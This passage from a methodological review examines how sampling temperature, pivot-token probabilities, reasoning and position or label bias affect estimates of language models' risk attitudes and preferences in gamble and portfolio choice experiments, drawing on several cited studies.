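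They prove that the average of these probabilities over many runs equals the frequency of each choice. For any given opening, the probability at the pivot token is the chance that the run ends in that option. Averaging over all openings must then give the overall chance. The variance of a sampled choice has two parts:

Var(choice) = Var(b) + average of b(1 − b)

Here b is the probability read at the pivot token. Reading b removes the second part, which comes from sampling the pivot token, and leaves only the variation between openings.

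Sun and Zhang tested the method on GPT-4o, which had to choose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents and varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each of the 16 prices. The average variance across prices was 0.1109 for sampled choices and 0.0046 for the probabilities, so about 96% of the variance in the choices came from the draw of the pivot token.

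They then fitted a logit model to estimate how sensitive the choice was to price. With all the runs, the price coefficient was −0.463. They repeatedly drew a single run per price and refitted the logit model. The average estimate was −0.468 from probabilities and −8.754 from choices. With so few choices, the language model may by chance switch brands cleanly at one price, which makes the best-fitting slope infinitely steep. Estimates from probabilities needed 5 runs per price to land within 10% of the full-sample coefficient with 95% confidence, and estimates from choices needed 93. Landing within 5% took 16 runs with probabilities and 383 with choices.

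The gain would shrink if a model reasoned at length. If the reasoning nearly always makes one option certain before the model names it, b is close to 0 or 1, so the second part of the variance is almost zero and reading b is hardly better than recording the choice. Sun and Zhang also warn that some interfaces hide the reasoning and that a model may weigh several options before settling on one, which makes the pivot token hard to locate.

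Their proof requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation. At any other temperature, the software draws the opening words from a different distribution, so the average of the recorded probabilities need not match the choice frequencies at any temperature. One-token answers avoid this problem because their distribution at each temperature can be calculated from a single set of scores. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for ratings from 0 to 5, which it requested at the start of each reply. The interfaces returned log-probabilities instead of raw scores, but the two differ only by a constant that cancels. In the running menu, the log odds of −2.5 at τ = 1 become −1.25 at τ = 2, which gives the 22%.

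Interfaces often return only the 20 most probable first tokens, so an unlikely option can be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives each missing option an equal share of the unlisted probability, capped at the lowest probability of any listed option. If none of the options is listed, the method treats them all as equally likely. That may be acceptable for surveys, but in a gamble experiment it would record a failure to answer as exact indifference between the gambles.

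### Answers longer than one token

Temperature never changes which token has the highest probability. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling a distribution over answers. But when answers have several tokens, the software rescales the scores at each position separately, so the most probable answer can change. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* therefore recalculates the probabilities at every position for each temperature and truncation rule.

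Suppose a model can reply "the cash", "the ticket" or "neither", where each word is one token. At τ = 1, it starts with "the" 60% of the time and then picks either noun with equal probability, so "neither" is the most common answer at 40% and the other two get 30% each. At τ = 0.5, the chance of starting with "the" rises to 69%, so the two-word answers get 35% each and "neither" gets 31%. Applying the one-token formula to the three complete answers would wrongly give "neither" 47%. At τ = 0, the model always starts with "the", so it never answers "neither".

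The probability of a first token can mislead. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that it is only an upper bound on the probability of the complete answer, since several answers may share the token. In the same example, "The" has a probability of 60%, but no answer that begins with it has more than 30%.

Single letters avoid most but not all of these difficulties. In Buchanan and Foster's main experiment, a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's answers were outside the menu, and the share rose to a third when they changed the wording. Some models put asterisks before their choice to mark bold type, as GPT-4o did in most of Sun and Zhang's runs, and the odds between the options may differ before and after the asterisks. The same letter can also correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of these tokens.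 If A has two such tokens and B only one, all with equal scores, A's total probability is twice B's at every temperature, so raising τ doesn't bring the choice closer to an even split.

Buchanan and Foster also let four of the open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 (8B) but only from 0.249 to 0.260 in Gemma 2. The estimated β fell in Llama and Ministral and rose in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B). These estimates still summarise the choices, but κ no longer has its exact meaning because sampling now affects every step of the reasoning. A risk attitude measured from one-token answers may therefore not carry over to models that reason before answering.

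### Hidden scores and fixed temperatures

These methods need access that companies increasingly restrict. Buchanan and Foster counted GPT-4o's choices because, they write, OpenAI's interface exposes no log-probabilities, but Sun and Zhang had already read GPT-4o's log-probabilities through that interface. The restriction does apply to newer models. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Create chat completion*, the supported settings differ between models, particularly reasoning models. Users on the company's developer forum quote error messages stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*) and that GPT-5 models don't support the temperature setting (*Temperature in GPT-5 models*). The software company Braintrust says GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when the user switches reasoning off.

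Anthropic's newer models have similar limits. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, users can still turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5 at effort settings up to "high", so researchers can ask for an immediate answer.

If the provider keeps τ fixed but secret and does not truncate, a researcher can estimate β and the ratio κ/τ from repeated choices. That is enough to compare the risk attitudes of two such models, but not to tell whether the more consistent one has a larger κ or a lower temperature.

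## Experiments that change the sampling temperature

When a model answers with one token, a higher temperature moves every choice between two options towards an even split, by an amount determined by the softmax formula. Experiments can show how much this affects a researcher's conclusions, and what happens when the model writes more than one token or the choices contain other errors.

Foster varied the temperature in a game called asymmetric matching pennies. One player, Row, earns more when the two players' choices match, and the other, Column, earns more when they differ. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half of the time regardless of the prize for winning with Top, while Column chooses Left less often as that prize grows. Three open-weight models answered with a single letter at temperatures between 0.25 and 2. Higher temperatures moved their choice frequencies towards one half, which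 is always Row's equilibrium frequency but is not Column's when the prize is large. Anyone who tested only Row could therefore conclude that a higher temperature improves a model's play.

The same mistake is possible with gambles. If a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent between the gambles on a menu, raising a risk-averse model's temperature moves its choice frequencies closer to a risk-neutral model's without changing its utility function.

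### A sensitivity fitted at five temperatures

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measured how closely a model's choices follow expected utility at different temperatures. It set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and assumed that the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their expected utilities times a number called sensitivity. A sensitivity of zero means random choice, and a very high one means the model almost always takes the best option. If sampling were the only source of error, the sensitivity would be κ/τ, with the unit of utility equal to the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

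OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did two tasks. In one, they picked an insurance claim from a menu of two to four, and the outcome depended on how many of two investigators would agree that the claim warranted investigation. In the other, they picked among gambles on urns that paid between $0 and $3. Some of the urns had an uncertain composition, in the style of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment. At each of five temperatures, a model faced about 100 menus, each in three orders, which gave 300 choices. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the highest that Anthropic's interface allowed.

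The model first wrote a short assessment of each claim or urn, and in a later call it chose among the assessed options. Another model turned each assessment into a list of numbers. Helzner used those numbers and the choices to jointly estimate the first model's beliefs, utilities and sensitivity.

The table shows the change in sensitivity per unit of temperature. The last column is the probability, given the data and the statistical model, that sensitivity falls as temperature rises.

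| Model and task | Slope | 90% interval | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity on the urns was 110 at temperature 0, 107 at 0.3, 100 at 0.7, 84 at 1.0 and 52 at 1.5. If two urns differed in expected utility by 0.02, which is 6 cents if utility is proportional to money, GPT-4o would take the better urn about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% at 1.5. Sensitivity clearly declined overall, but the order of neighbouring temperatures is uncertain. The probability that sensitivity fell at all four steps was 0.09 for the urns and 0.12 for the claims.

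Claude's estimates moved up and down without a trend as the temperature rose. On the claims they were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55. Temperature may still have had an effect. Helzner calculated that, on the claims, the design could reliably detect a slope only if it was about 36 or steeper. Claude's sensitivity averaged 67.5, so it would have had to fall by about half between temperatures 0 and 1. A slope as steep as GPT-4o's on the same task would probably have gone undetected.

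The evidence that the two models differ is correspondingly weak. On the claims, the probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's was 0.82, and it didn't change when Helzner dropped GPT-4o's results at temperature 1.5 to make the temperature ranges more alike. When he refitted all the data with three other prior distributions for sensitivity, GPT-4o's slopes stayed clearly negative and Claude's stayed inconclusive.

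### Fitted noise is not the temperature setting

Helzner's sensitivity is the inverse of the size of the choice noise, which logit models often call a temperature. He warns against confusing this temperature with the sampling temperature, and his estimates show how much the two can differ.

If sampling were the only noise and κ stayed constant, a model's sensitivity at temperature 0.3 would be five times its sensitivity at 1.5. For GPT-4o on the urns, it was about twice as high. Claude's sensitivity on the urns should have been five times as high at 0.2 as at 1.0, but the estimates were 56 at 0.2 and 66 at 1.0. At temperature 0, where the software adds no sampling noise, sensitivity should be unlimited, but GPT-4o's estimate was 110.

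The fitted noise is larger than the sampling noise because the statistical model treats every choice it cannot explain as random. A language model that changes its choice when the options change places looks noisy, even if it answers each version of the menu the same way every time. So does one whose reasons for choosing are lost when its assessments are converted into numbers. These errors need not shrink as the temperature falls, and at low temperatures they can make up most of the fitted noise, so lowering the temperature further has little effect on it. Sampling matters more at higher temperatures. Between 1.0 and 1.5, GPT-4o's sensitivity on the urns fell by a factor of 1.6, close to the factor of 1.5 in the formula, although the intervals around both estimates are wide.

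The prior also pulls very high estimates down. For the urns, it put 90% of its weight on sensitivities between about 10 and 124. But the data narrowed the spread of the estimates to about a third of the prior's on a logarithmic scale, so the prior does not explain most of the gap between the predicted sensitivity of more than 300 for Claude at temperature 0.2 and the estimate of 56.

Temperature also affected both the assessments and the choices. The models wrote new assessments at each temperature, so the descriptions they chose among changed along with the randomness of the choice. GPT-4o's decline could come from worse assessments, more random choices or both. A researcher could separate these effects by generating the assessments once and varying the temperature only for the choice. Helzner leaves such tests to future work.

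His experiment also cannot show whether either model was risk averse, because choices without stated chances do not separate beliefs from utilities. An ambiguity-averse model, which dislikes urns of unknown composition, could appear to have pessimistic beliefs about those urns and high sensitivity. If no beliefs could reproduce its choices, it would appear to have low sensitivity instead.

Gambles with stated chances should in principle help, because they fix the beliefs. But in simulations, Helzner found almost no benefit at realistic sample sizes. Replacing 25 of 50 choices without stated chances with choices that had them narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1% and did not detectably improve the estimates of sensitivity. By comparison, going from 25 choices to 50 of the same kind cut the typical error of the sensitivity estimates by 27%. The simulated gambles were not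 specially designed to reveal utility, so better-chosen menus might help more.

### Rankings that hardly move

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether temperature changes a model's apparent preferences. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting Earth. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the mean utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples per question made more difference than the temperature.

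These utilities can stay stable even when the model's choice frequencies change a lot. Suppose three outcomes have token scores of 0, 1 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the second over the first 73% of the time and the third over the first 95% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the frequencies are 62% and 82%. From the second pair of frequencies, a researcher who ignores the temperature would infer utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which are half as large as the original ones and have a correlation of 1 with them. For one-token answers, temperature changes only the scale of the inferred utilities, which doesn't affect the correlation.

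Two sets of utilities can also correlate above 0.99 and still differ in ways that matter for gambles. For example, if one chooser's utility equals the amount of money and another's equals that amount raised to the power 0.8, their utilities correlate at 0.996 over amounts from $0 to $100 in steps of $10. But a 5% chance of $100 is worth $5 to the first chooser, who is risk-neutral, and only $2.36 to the second. The check by Mazeika and colleagues is therefore good evidence that temperature does not change the ranking of very different outcomes, but weaker evidence that it leaves risk attitudes unchanged.

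In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in different settings, such as while writing a news article or a Reddit post. The average correlation between the rankings from two settings was 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another.

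They tested temperature on a different task, in which Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Across six temperatures from 0 to 1, the answers differed significantly in 8 of 150 comparisons (5%), about as many as chance would produce at a 5% significance threshold. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the setting did so in 37%.

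This test would not easily detect a general move towards an even split. Trhlik and colleagues kept only the decisions that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, about 80% of them, which removes many of the close calls that temperature affects most. Their statistic also measures whether the 105 pairs of countries shift in a common direction. A higher temperature lowers the favourite's share in every pair, but the favourite is coded first in some pairs and second in others, so the shifts can largely cancel. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that temperature did not systematically favour particular countries.

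*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares whole models instead of outcomes. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible actions that express opposite cultural values, such as obedience and personal choice, and a model's score is the share of its answers on one side. Eleven models answered at a temperature of 0 and again at the temperature their vendors recommend. The two runs ranked the models more similarly than chance would produce. A ranking can stay the same even if every model's score moves towards one half, so this result supports comparing models at a shared temperature, but not using a model's score at one temperature to estimate its score at another.

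### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, repeated answers to the same prompt should be identical, and in the experiment by Didenko and colleagues they nearly were. Each of 20 models answered every scenario at least 30 times. A typical model gave the same answer to a scenario in 99.5% of runs, and six models never varied. The researchers calculated that each model's thousands of answers were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones, or about one per scenario.

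Answers that are the same every time contain very little information about noise or the exact curvature of utility. Suppose a model chooses between a 5% chance of $100 and various sure amounts, and always takes the gamble over $2.50 but never over $7.50. If its utility is money raised to a power r, any r between about 0.81 and 1.16 fits these choices perfectly, so the model could be mildly risk averse, risk neutral or mildly risk seeking. Asking each question a hundred times would not narrow the range, but adding a choice between the gamble and a sure $5 would.

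The noise parameter, sensitivity, is harder to estimate. If every observed choice is the best available one, only the prior distribution keeps the estimate finite, as Helzner points out. A precise sensitivity estimate from such data therefore mostly reflects the prior.

A language model can also give the same answers every time without those answers fitting any utility curvature. Suppose it always chooses a gamble over a sure $7.50 but always refuses the same gamble when the alternative is a sure $2.50. No utility that rises with money allows both choices. A logit model can fit them only by assuming a great deal of noise, even though the language model's answers never vary, and the estimated risk attitude then depends on how the error model treats the contradictory choices. Before fitting anything, a researcher can count the menus on which repeated answers disagree and check whether the remaining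 choices are consistent with a single switching point.

Raising the temperature to create variation does not always work. Foster gave models a task in which the prompt stated the probability with which to choose each letter, from 1% to 99%. Whenever the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 31B chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at six temperatures up to 1.5. To produce no exceptions in the 3,840 answers at 1.5, the favoured letter's token score probably has to lead by more than 10 on average. Higher temperatures make replies invalid before they produce useful variation. At a temperature of 2, 13% of Gemma's replies in the matching-pennies game and 20% in the stated-probability task were invalid. Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95% of replies were valid, which ruled out 1.5 for Qwen3.8 27B and 1.25 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. For models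 like Gemma, researchers can measure the lead directly from the token scores.

#### Why answers still vary

Some outputs change between runs even at temperature 0. In the data of Didenko and colleagues, the least consistent model, Sonar Pro, gave consistent answers on 91.7% of runs. They quote Anthropic's warning that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". They also describe a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open-weight model and got 80 different texts. The usual cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the makeup of each batch slightly changes the computed scores. When the company used software whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

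This variation differs from the noise in the logit model because the share of answers for each option depends on the server's traffic and does not measure how strongly the model prefers one of them. A tiny change in the scores can reverse a choice only when the two options are almost tied, so the model is probably close to indifferent on a menu where its answers vary. When a model writes a long text, a near tie at an early token can also change the text that follows.

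Setting the temperature to 0 does not make an estimate more accurate either. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's warning that it may only turn variation between repeated answers into variation between questions. Suppose a model's chance of taking the gamble is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of menus. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%, and the variance between menus triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated answers then agree, but an average over a small set of menus may be no more reliable than before.

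### When the model reasons before it chooses

When a model reasons before choosing, the temperature affects which considerations it mentions and how it does the arithmetic. The randomness therefore acts mostly on how the model evaluates the options, as in preference noise, and only a little on the final comparison, where response noise acts.

Foster read 20 replies from his experiment, in all of which Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned as Column. The model worked out an equilibrium mixture in every reply, though not always completely or correctly, and then argued for one action instead of randomising. In the ten replies that ended in Right, it picked the action with the larger weight in the equilibrium. In the ten that ended in Left, it treated the two actions as tied and chose between them based on the players' joint earnings. The replies show that the model can judge the same kind of game by two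 different standards, but not how often sampling alone changes its argument, because Foster selected ten of each and the prompts differed in their letters and order.

This kind of noise can change which option a model prefers. Suppose that a model's reasoning about the running menu, $10 for sure or a 5% chance of $100, begins with the size of the prize 55% of the time and with the expected value 45% of the time. If it begins with the expected value, the model takes the $10. If it begins with the prize, the model argues for the gamble 55% of the time and for the $10 otherwise. A single token determines the outcome at each of these two steps. The model then takes the gamble 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 48% of the time at 0.25, and always at 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore makes a model that usually takes the sure $10, as a risk-neutral chooser would, look strongly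 risk seeking. If the model answers with a single token, changing the temperature can never reverse which option it chooses more often.

Menus with a dominated option could show whether temperature adds noise mainly to the evaluation or to the final comparison. If it affects mainly the evaluation, a higher temperature should rarely lead a model to choose an option that pays less in every case, because almost any sensible argument ranks that option lower. If it affects the final comparison, such mistakes should become common when the two options are close in value.

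Reasoning can also make a model's choices less variable. At a temperature of 1 in Foster's stated-probability task, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in 46 after reasoning. Qwen3.8's choices were off the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points without reasoning and 18.4 with it. These results fit Buchanan and Foster's finding that reasoning raised κ in the four models they tested. They do not show that the models' preferences became stronger, because the task offered no prizes and told the models which letter to choose more often.

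Foster varied the temperature only for immediate answers. With reasoning on, the open-weight models ran at a temperature of 1, except in a small control at 0 with one reply per prompt. Trhlik and colleagues varied the temperature for reasoned choices, but their test could easily miss a shift towards an even split. So neither experiment measures the effect of temperature on how often models choose each gamble after reasoning.

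Many commercial models restrict the temperature setting, which rules out this measurement. Foster set the temperature to 1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose interfaces accepted a setting, and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default. An interface that accepts 1 may still refuse other values. Companies also return only summaries of the reasoning, so researchers cannot see where two runs of a commercial model diverged. Researchers who run open-weight models such as Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning can set any temperature and read the full reasoning.

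## Experiments with swapped and identical options: position and label bias

Unlike sampling noise, a bias toward one position in the list of options can change which option a model picks more often when it answers with one token. Repeating the question doesn't reduce this effect.

Suppose the option that comes first gets a premium of a token-score units over the one that comes second. In a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, the logit formula becomes

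P(gamble) = Λ((κ · ΔV + a)/τ) when the gamble comes first

P(gamble) = Λ((κ · ΔV − a)/τ) when the gamble comes second

where ΔV is again the gamble's advantage in expected utility. The model is indifferent at ΔV = −a/κ in the first order and at ΔV = a/κ in the second, so the premium shifts the point of indifference by a/κ. The temperature divides everything inside the brackets and has no effect on the shift.

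For a risk-neutral model with κ = 0.1 per dollar and a = 1, the shift is $10. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to this model. An experimenter who always lists the gamble first will find the model indifferent between the gamble and a sure $60, while one who always lists it second will find the model indifferent at $40. If utility is money raised to a power r, the first experimenter infers an r of about 1.36 (risk seeking) and the second infers about 0.76 (risk averse).

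In the running example, the model chooses between $10 for sure and a 5% chance of $100. At a temperature of 1, it takes the gamble 62% of the time when the gamble is listed first and 18% when it is listed second. At a temperature of 0.25, these rates are 88% and 0.2%, respectively. Lowering the temperature makes the effect of order easier to see, but the effect is worth $10 at both temperatures.

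### Two identical portfolios

The most direct way to measure the premium is to offer the same option twice. Buchanan and Foster did this with each of their 170 portfolios, listing it as both A and B. Any lean towards one answer must then come from the place or the letter. They summarise the lean in an index:

index = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)) = 2 / (1 + exp(|a|/τ))

The index is 1 when both letters are equally likely and 0 when one letter gets all the probability. Among the open-weight models it ranged from 0.000 for Gemma 4 to 0.836 for Llama 3.1 (8B). At a temperature of 1, the formula gives |a| = ln(2/index − 1), and dividing |a| by κ converts it to percentage points of return.

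The mirrored menus give a second measurement of the premium. In each pair, A's lead over B includes the premium both times, while the utility difference changes sign, so half the sum of the two leads is the premium. The table compares the two measurements, with a minus sign for a premium on the second place. The identical-option columns give only the premium's size because the index does not show its direction.

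| Model | Index | Premium, identical options | In points of return | Average premium, ordinary menus | In points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0000 | over 10 | over 7 | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0009 | 7.7 | 12 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0144 | 4.9 | 16 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0876 | 3.1 | 31 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.2689 | 1.9 | 12 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
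| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.7974 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.8364 | 0.33 | 8.6 | 0.17 | 4.5 |

Converting the index to a premium gives only a rough figure because the index is an average over 170 menus. The formula flattens out as the premium grows, so a few menus with little bias raise the average index a lot. The converted figure is therefore a lower limit on the average size of the premium.

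Llama 3.1 (8B) comes closest to treating identical portfolios equally, but its scores respond so weakly to returns that even a small premium is worth 8.6 points. Gemma 4 has the worst index but one of the smallest premiums on ordinary menus. The index therefore reflects both a model's position bias and how strongly its scores respond to returns.

The premium is also much larger on identical options than on ordinary menus for every model except Gemma 2, so a single constant a cannot describe those models. Ministral's 31-point premium exceeds the 16-point difference between the highest and lowest expected returns in the whole experiment. If that premium applied to every menu, Ministral would often choose a clearly worse portfolio because it came first, but it never did so in the tests described below.

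For most of the closed models, Buchanan and Foster had only 20 sampled answers per menu. An unbiased model would get an index of about 0.82 from 20 answers, because its counts would rarely split 10 to 10. The closed models scored between 0.000 and 0.072, too low for sampling error to explain.

The researchers also report that the models with the strongest position bias shifted their odds between two portfolios most when a worse third portfolio joined the menu. However, the link is weak in their own results, with a correlation of only about 0.24 between the two indices across the twelve models. Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios almost equally but is among the models most affected by a third option, and Ministral shows the reverse pattern. Scale also matters. In the three models that the researchers trained to scales of 1, 2 and 4, the index for identical options stayed above 0.99, while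 the index for the third option fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

### When the place decides the choice

Buchanan and Foster write that the bias has "no economic consequence", since models give in to it only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and then either letter leads to the same investment. An appendix to their paper contradicts this. It counts how often a model picks the same place in both versions of a mirrored menu, which means that the place decided the choice. The seven open-weight models each saw 180 mirrored pairs of three kinds:

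- When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk, the place decided none of the 1,260 choices.
- When a higher return came with more risk, it decided 14%, from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 (8B).
- When the two portfolios had equal utility according to the fitted formula, it decided 42%, and 59% for Llama 3.1 (70B).

When position determines the choice, the model picks the portfolio it values less in one of the two orders. By the model's own valuation, this loses at most |a|/κ. With the average premiums in the table, that is 0.4 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 (8B), or up to $40 and $450 a year on a $10,000 investment.

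Position bias distorts measurements more, because experimenters look for menus on which the model is close to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's sample menu lists the safer portfolio first. The estimates for Llama 3.1 (8B) give the riskier portfolio an advantage of 3.2 points and the first position an advantage of 4.5 points, so the model leans slightly towards the safer portfolio. A researcher who used only this order would infer a risk aversion β of about 0.020, whereas the corrected estimate is 0.009.

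*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba that gave four commercial models multiple-choice exam questions with the answers in every possible order. Position bias was detectable only when the model answered between roughly 60% and 95% of the questions correctly. Above that range, the model's knowledge outweighed any premium for position, just as a clearly better portfolio did on the menus.

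The premium also depends on the menu. Buchanan and Foster drew ten random sets of menus, and Qwen 3 (8B) had an average premium of −0.99 on them, against +0.30 on the menus they had selected for the main estimates, so it favoured the first place in one design and the second in the other. Gemma 2's premium differed by 0.90 between the easiest and hardest thirds of the menus, more than its average of 0.79. Llama 3.1 (70B)'s premium differed by only 0.07, against an average of 0.56.

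Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that models comparing résumés and colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later options when the quality was lower. Nobody seems to have tested this with gambles. If the pattern held there, an experimenter who always listed the gamble first would find risk seeking on attractive menus and risk aversion on poor ones, and might mistake this position bias for a change in the model's attitude to risk.

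Yin and colleagues also found that order can lead models to choose strictly inferior options. This never happened with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, which may have been easier to judge because a worse portfolio was worse on two printed numbers, whereas résumés have no such numbers to compare.

### Models trained to reason

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested how the order of options affects choices between gambles. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders. Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. Their measure of order consistency compares how often a model picks a given gamble in the two orders. It is 1 if the frequencies are equal and 0 if the model always picks the first option.

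Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost the same choices in both orders of the options. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly sensitive to order. The 360 people who answered the same questions resembled the reasoning models in this respect. Pairs of open-weight models that differed mainly in their training showed the same difference, and Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning causes it.

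The reasoning models also mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected value, and no pair in the experiment had equal expected values. The closest was a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, worth $33.00 and $32.64. A model that calculates these values always has a reason to prefer one gamble, so position has little effect on its choice. The experiment therefore can't show what reasoning models do when they value both gambles equally. Foster found that order matters mainly at such ties, even after reasoning, which suggests that the premium may still exist.

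Asking an ordinary model to reason is less reliable. When Buchanan and Foster's four models explained themselves before choosing, the premium grew in magnitude in every case. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B), from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2, while in Qwen 3 (8B) it changed sign, from 0.30 to −1.14. The rise in κ was too small to compensate. In points of return, Llama's premium went from 4.5 to 14 and Gemma 2's from 2.9 to 8.2.

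By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced position bias in almost all models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Finding the correct answer to an exam question gives a model a strong reason to choose one option, but a choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer unless the model settles on a standard, as the models trained in mathematical reasoning seem to do. Ge and colleagues suspect that asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation may only make them wordier.

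A model can have position bias even if it chooses each position about equally often overall. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models judged which of two speakers, presented in random order, had behaved in a certain way. Twelve models chose the first speaker 45% to 58% of the time, and three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Because most comparisons are easy, a model's overall count can look balanced even if position decides the hard ones.

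### Place or label

In Buchanan and Foster's menus, the first portfolio is always A, so their premium combines position bias and label bias. To separate the two, an experimenter can offer identical options and vary which letter comes first. If the first option leads by 1.2 score units when labeled A and by 0.4 when labeled B, the premium for coming first is half the sum, 0.8, and the premium for the letter A is half the difference, 0.4.

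Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position contributes more to the bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributed the bias mainly to the label tokens, because models give some letters more probability before taking the content into account. It found that the effect of position was less regular and varied with the model and the task.

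More recent experiments mostly point to the place:

- In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images. With meaningless two-character codes as labels, it still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, when an even spread would have given 27.8%.
- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering of long lists of options, and most models still favoured the early places.
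- On legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that the bias depended first on the place and second on the label.

Buchanan and Foster report, without giving figures, that randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference to their results. But labels did make a difference in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), where an early Claude model avoided the first position more strongly when the options were numbered than when they were lettered.

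Mazeika and colleagues tried several pairs of labels, including Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and X and Y, and GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed. But they had pooled both orders of every question. If the labels stay in place when the outcomes swap places, each outcome gets each label equally often, so pooling hides label bias as well as position bias.

If an experimenter moves the gamble from second to first and changes its label from B to A, the two versions of the menu together balance both position bias and label bias. If the gamble keeps its label, only position bias cancels. Descriptive labels such as "Safe" and "Risky" have to stay with their options, so swapping can't remove a model's preference for the word "Safe".

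### Does "always A" express indifference?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more favourably. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered A whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has a meaningful preference and uses "always pick A" to express indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to do the same with B. On this view, always choosing A should count as a 50–50 preference, which is what averaging over both orders gives.

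Their main evidence is that utilities predict a model's other choices much better after this averaging. They also note that the lean is in the same direction on nearly all pairs where a model has no firm preference, and that it is less common in larger models.

A constant premium predicts the same answers when noise is low. Suppose the car is worth $4,000 to the model, κ is 6 score units per thousand dollars, and the first position has a premium of 12 score units, equal to $2,000. The table gives A's lead over B in score units.

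| Amount of money | Lead of A, money first | Lead of A, car first | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −6 | 30 | the car both times |
| $3,000 | 6 | 18 | A both times |
| $10,000 | 48 | −24 | the money both times |

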